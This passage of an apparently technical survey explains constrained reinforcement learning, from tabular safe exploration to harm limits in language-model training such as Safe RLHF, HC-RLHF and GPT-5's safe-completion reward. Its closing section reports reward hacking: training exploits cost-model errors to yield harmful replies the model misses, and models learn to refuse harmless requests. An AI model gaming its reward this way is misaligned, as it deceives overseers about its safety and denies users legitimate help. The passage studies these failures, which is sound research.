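They also point out that García and Fernández's method assumes that similar situations are about equally safe, which is not always true, for example near the edge of a cliff. Their own agent can observe which states within a few steps are unsafe, as a robot with sensors might, but it has to learn where its actions lead. It counts the results of each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate the risk of the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as possible after the first step.

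Suppose an action can lead to one of three places, one of them unsafe, and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each. After 27 tries that never led to the unsafe place, that place still has a count of 1 out of 30, so the estimated risk is 3.3%. To account for uncertainty in this estimate, the agent can use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the average and the variance, to bound the risk below 13% with 90% confidence. More safe tries lower the bound, and the agent never has to enter the unsafe place.

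Before the first try, the same calculation gives a bound above 100%, so a cautious agent needs some prior knowledge or has to accept a risk it cannot yet bound. The bound is only approximate for more than one step. The method also cannot account for dangers beyond sensor range, such as a slope the robot won't be able to climb back up.

### Running only policies that are already known to be safe

Li and colleagues, who also explained why one cannot filter a front over rewards for safety, present an algorithm that stays within its limits throughout learning. It works for problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps per episode. The agent begins with one policy that it knows to be strictly below every limit, and it knows what that policy costs. In each episode, it does the following:

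1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its records. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries.
2. It adds the margin to every reward. Actions that it has rarely tried then look attractive, which makes it explore.
3. It moves its plan towards these optimistic rewards, but considers only plans that would meet the limits if the costs were as low as the margins allow. This leaves every truly safe policy available.
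4. It calculates how much the resulting candidate policy could cost if the estimates were wrong in the worst direction.
5. If this pessimistic cost is within the limits, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it chooses at random between the candidate and the known safe policy, with probabilities that keep the average cost within the limits.

Suppose the limit is 25, the known policy has an average cost of 10, and the candidate's could be as high as 40. The agent runs each with probability 0.5, so the average cost is at most 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. Once better data bring the candidate's pessimistic cost down to 28, the agent needs the known policy in only one episode out of six, and at 25 or below it can run the candidate every time.

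At the end, the agent averages the visit counts of all the policies it ran and derives a single policy from the average. Since each set of visit counts met the limits, the average does too.

The algorithm handles several rewards with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev score, which compares each reward with the best that any safe policy could earn. The agent estimates these best values by learning one extra policy per reward, under the same safety rules. In a second version, the agent explores without knowing the user's preference and can later compute a safe policy for any preference from the same data.

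Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy breaks a limit in any of the T episodes, and that the final policy's shortfall relative to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

"No violation" here refers to expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy before the episode. In the example, half of the episodes use a policy whose average cost might be 40, so the objection to the coin toss between two policies for the tank also applies to this guarantee.

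### When no safe policy is known

The algorithm needs a starting policy that is already known to satisfy the limit. A cautious, rule-based controller may be available for a car, but a new chemical process may have nothing similar. The starting policy's cost should also be well below the limit, because the main term of the bound on the shortfall is proportional to (D/m)², where D is the largest possible cost of an episode and m is the distance between the starting policy's cost and the limit. With D = 100 and a limit of 25, this factor is about 44 if the starting policy has a cost of 10, and 10,000 if it has a cost of 24.

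If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy repeatedly, without breaking any limit, until it has measured the cost well enough. With D = 100, m = 15 and a million episodes in total, the measurement takes at most about 6,500 episodes at 95% confidence. Half the distance would take about four times as many.

An agent that starts without a known safe policy has to find one by trying policies that may be unsafe. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation during this first stage stays below a bound that does not grow with further learning. After that stage, every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability. The bound can still be large, because it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps per episode and the square of the number of states. It also grows as the safest policy gets closer to the limit. García and Fernández's objection therefore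 holds in a weaker form. An agent that starts without a known safe policy may have to break its limit, but only for a limited time.

### From small tables to neural networks

Li and colleagues' guarantee depends on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot with cameras almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so its counts would stay near zero and its margins of error would stay wide. The robot would then run the known safe policy most of the time. A neural network can generalise from similar states, but the theorem does not cover the resulting errors.

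The guaranteed learning speed is also very low, even for tiny problems. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a cost limit of 5 and a starting policy with a cost of 2.5, the bound guarantees a shortfall below a tenth of the greatest possible return only after about 500 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound describes the worst case, and the algorithm may well learn much faster, but the theorem does not establish how much faster.

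PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 of 24 benchmark cases after 500 million training steps, on robots far too complex for tabular methods. But nothing guarantees that it will do so on another task, or that any particular policy during training will stay within the limit.

Yu and colleagues both analyze and test the same multiplier rule. In the tabular case, they prove that the policy and the multiplier converge if neither reacts too strongly to the other. They also bound how far the resulting policy can exceed the limit and how much reward it can lose. A more strongly reacting multiplier tightens the bound on the excess but loosens the bound on the lost reward. This trade-off hardly appeared in their neural network tests on Ant. At every strength they tried, from their default to the strongest possible, the final cost was within the limit, and the reward varied only between 3,086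 and 3,200.

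## Limits on harm in the training of language models

Developers who want to limit a language model's harm usually train a second model to estimate it, because there is no formula for how harmful a paragraph of text is. By contrast, a simulator can count exactly how many steps a robot spends in a hazardous area. As with the chemical plant, safety conflicts with usefulness. A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like a plant that never runs, while one that answers everything will sometimes explain how to build a bomb.

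### State, action, reward and cost

The language model is the policy. In the usual setup, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the run ends after that reply, so the return is a single reward and discounting has no effect. The policy is randomised because the model samples its words.

The reward comes from people, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score r, to predict their choices:

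P(a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Only differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Such a shift does not matter for a reward, but a limit on cost needs a meaningful zero.

Training also subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the one it started from, which keeps the text fluent. For any multiplier λ on the cost c, there is then exactly one best policy:

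new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp((r − λc)/β)

At least in theory, this case therefore avoids the tank controller's problem, in which a useless action and a dangerous one tied at the right λ.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to the training of language models. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

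The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harm rankings trained a cost model. Crowdworkers also marked each reply as safe or harmful, and a reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, because the cost model learned to give harmful replies a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. Since costs can be negative, very safe replies, such as answers about gardening, can offset harmful ones, such as instructions on making a weapon. For example, the average is exactly zero if a fifth of the replies have a cost of 8 and the rest have a cost of −2. A designer can reduce this problem by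 requiring an average well below zero.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each round used newly labelled replies, and from the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave. On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means raters would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

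Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights favored one aim at the other's expense, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results. In theory, a weight fixed at the multiplier's final value should do just as well, because only one policy is best for that value. The adjusted multiplier probably did better because it made training easier, or because the right weight lay between those they tried.

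In the third round, the model was already within its limit, so training concentrated on helpfulness. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests that Safe RLHF may stop reducing harm too early for this reason. But any limit stops affecting training once the agent meets it. If the remaining harm is unacceptable, either the designer has set the limit too loosely or the cost model does not measure that harm.

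Several successors keep the two signals but change the training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the resources needed to train three models and works more directly from the preference data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, with a cost model designed to respond to a reply's meaning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to models that also take images as input.

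### Testing the limit before release

A model can meet a limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final exam. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains under a stricter limit than the real one and then measures the costs of replies to m prompts that it has set aside. It releases the model only if

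average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs) / √m ≤ the limit

where t depends on the required confidence and is about 1.28 for 90%. Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 400 test prompts the left side is 0.14, so the model fails. With 4,000 it is −0.30, and the same model passes. If a model fails, the method returns no model at all.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the harm limit. If the trials were independent, this result is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the rate the researchers had allowed. The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model under five limits, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF reply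 less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

The guarantee covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the labels that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point of the cost, so a cost of 0 need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful replies.

### Limiting the worst replies

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) drops the limit on average harm and optimises CVaR, so that training concentrates on the worst replies. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a limit but applies it to the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the new model's costs and the starting model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. The total improvement must reach a set amount, and a designer can give the worst ranks more weight.

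This total counts ranks where the new model is worse as zero. With equal weights, a model could meet a required improvement of 10 by reducing the lower half of its costs by 30 each, for a total of 15, while making its worst replies much worse. According to the paper, the guarantee holds only if such setbacks vanish, which typically happens as training proceeds.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini judged replies against Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

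| Training | Replies the cost model rates safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost on its worst replies, and it was less helpful. Its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs. The exponential version, which gives bad replies more weight but still counts the rest, was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and did somewhat better on both safety tests.

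### Keeping a model safe when someone retrains it

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, and this can weaken its safety even when the new data are harmless. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of safety examples on which the model may get worse. They allow fine-tuning to raise the model's loss on the desired safe reply by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples.

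A count of violations changes in whole-number steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count for each example with max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)), which simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), and require the average to be at most 0.05. This limits the average worsening to 0.005, which gives the 5% guarantee by Markov's inequality, as in Dolgov and Durfee's conversion. Unlike in an ordinary average, examples on which the model improves count as zero, so they cannot offset those on which it worsens.

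They tested the method on fine-tuning data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows what share of replies to harmful prompts a classifier flagged, followed by accuracy on the new task.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, film reviews | 35%, 94% | 55%, 97% | 34%, 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, school maths | 35%, 17% | 64%, 63% | 36%, 27% |
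| Qwen 3.5 9B, school maths | 55%, 25% | 68%, 30% | 55%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 79%, 18% | 89%, 36% | 79%, 27% |

The constraint kept harm near its starting level, but the smallest model was much less accurate at maths as a result. Limiting the increase in harm also does not make an unsafe model safe, and the Llama model still gave harmful replies to 79% of the harmful prompts. On the 9-billion-parameter model, an existing method called SafeLoRA led to slightly fewer harmful replies than the constraint on all three tasks tested, although maths accuracy with SafeLoRA was only 26%.

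### Choosing between helpfulness and harmlessness after training

A children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers can train a separate model for each use, or they can train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and blend their parameters, a method called rewarded soups. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* trains a set of models for different preferences and reports a better Pareto front than either rewarded soups or fixed weighted sums. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the ε-constraint method, maximising one objective subject to minimum levels for the others. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models beat its baselines on every objective. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses models of up to 7 billion parameters, but its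 algorithm searches for a single balanced point, so users cannot choose between trade-offs.

A single model can also take the desired trade-off as part of its prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains such a model on up to three objectives and repeatedly shifts training towards the preferences the model currently handles worst. In one training run, the method produced the best Pareto front on most of its test tasks, with less training than the methods it was compared with. The biggest gains were in regions that a fixed mix of preferences had left undertrained.

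In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the degree of caution adjustable. The user picks the CVaR level α, and a small added network adjusts some of the model's parameters to match. This worked better than stating α in the prompt. The main tests used a model with 70 million parameters, and others used models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion. On a harmlessness test, the worst fifth of the smallest model's replies had an average score of 8.54 (higher is safer), compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that CVaR level and −2.83 for the original model.

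However, the adjustable setting added little on this test. A model trained only on its worst tenth scored 8.48 on the worst fifth and 9.14 on the worst 80%, where the adjustable model scored 9.19. The test measured only harmlessness, so it could not show whether a less cautious setting makes replies more helpful.

### How OpenAI combined the two scores in GPT-5

Most of these experiments used small models, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, a commercial model. Its predecessor, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. When someone asked for details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics, o3 answered in full, but it refused the same request when it was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 instead learned to judge its own answer, and to give general or alternative help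 where details would be dangerous.

For prompts related to safety, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s = h − h × (1 − s)

The reward h × s multiplies a reply's helpfulness h by its safety score s. It equals h − h(1 − s), so it subtracts a penalty for unsafe content, 1 − s, weighted by the reply's helpfulness. This differs from both a limit on harm and a weighted sum with fixed weights. A clear violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. For borderline replies, a higher score on one measure can still make up for a lower score on the other, so h = 1 with s = 0.5 earns as much as h = 0.5 with s = 1.

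The product also does not limit the rate of violations. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9 but a 20% chance of being a clear violation, while a cautious one has h = 0.5 and is certainly safe. Their expected rewards are 0.72 and 0.5, so training favours the detailed answer, and would until its chance of a violation passed 44%. A designer could make a separate penalty any size, but here a violation can reduce the reward by no more than the helpfulness of the reply. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their reward has no parameter for the acceptable rate of violations.

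On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when the intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differed in many ways besides safety training, so a smaller experiment that changed only the safety training is more informative. Human reviewers in that experiment rated 90% of replies safe from the model with the new training and 87% from the refusal-trained model. They found the model with the new training more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

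These comparisons show that the new training works better than training to refuse. Yuan and colleagues mention Safe RLHF as an alternative but did not test it, so the comparisons do not show whether a product works better than a limit.

### When the cost model is wrong

A limit on a learned cost restricts only the harm that the cost model detects. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, which they used for evaluation, misclassified about one reply in seven. Random errors of this size might be tolerable, but training favours replies with high reward and low estimated cost, including harmful replies that the cost model misses.

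*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this in a simple setting, where a system generates many replies, discards those that a learned safety model rejects and returns the remaining reply with the highest reward. The paper defines safety hacking as returning a reply that the safety model accepts but that breaks the true limit. How often this happens depends on how common such replies are and how high their rewards can go. Suppose 1% of the accepted replies are unsafe, and these always have the highest rewards. A system that picks the best of 100 accepted replies then returns an unsafe one 63% of the time.

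The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known evidence about reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better one, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of many samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found a corresponding failure with learned cost limits, on control tasks where the researchers knew the true cost. An agent with a cost model trained by the Bradley–Terry method met its learned limit, but its true cost exceeded the real limit. The paper's own method of learning the cost kept the true cost just below the real limit.

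Training can also exploit errors that favor caution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models refuse harmless or ambiguous requests when the reward is lopsided, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious replies among its examples of reward hacking. A low measured cost can therefore mean that the model has become less useful without becoming much safer.

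One common defence against errors in the learned scores is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, because the scores are more reliable for familiar kinds of replies. Another is to make the scores deliberately pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for rewards, but warns that too much pessimism makes training reject good policies. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in every round, so that each cost model was trained on the current model's replies. HC-RLHF's final safety test does not protect against these errors, because it uses the same cost model to score more replies.

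A check on a model's harmfulness needs a judge that played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues used a different language model as the judge and still called for human evaluation, because training may have exploited errors in their learned scores. The figure of 2.45% harmful replies in *Safe RLHF* came from human labels, so it is better evidence than a cost model's own scores. But human labels are imperfect too. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers disagreed on a third of the safety rankings.
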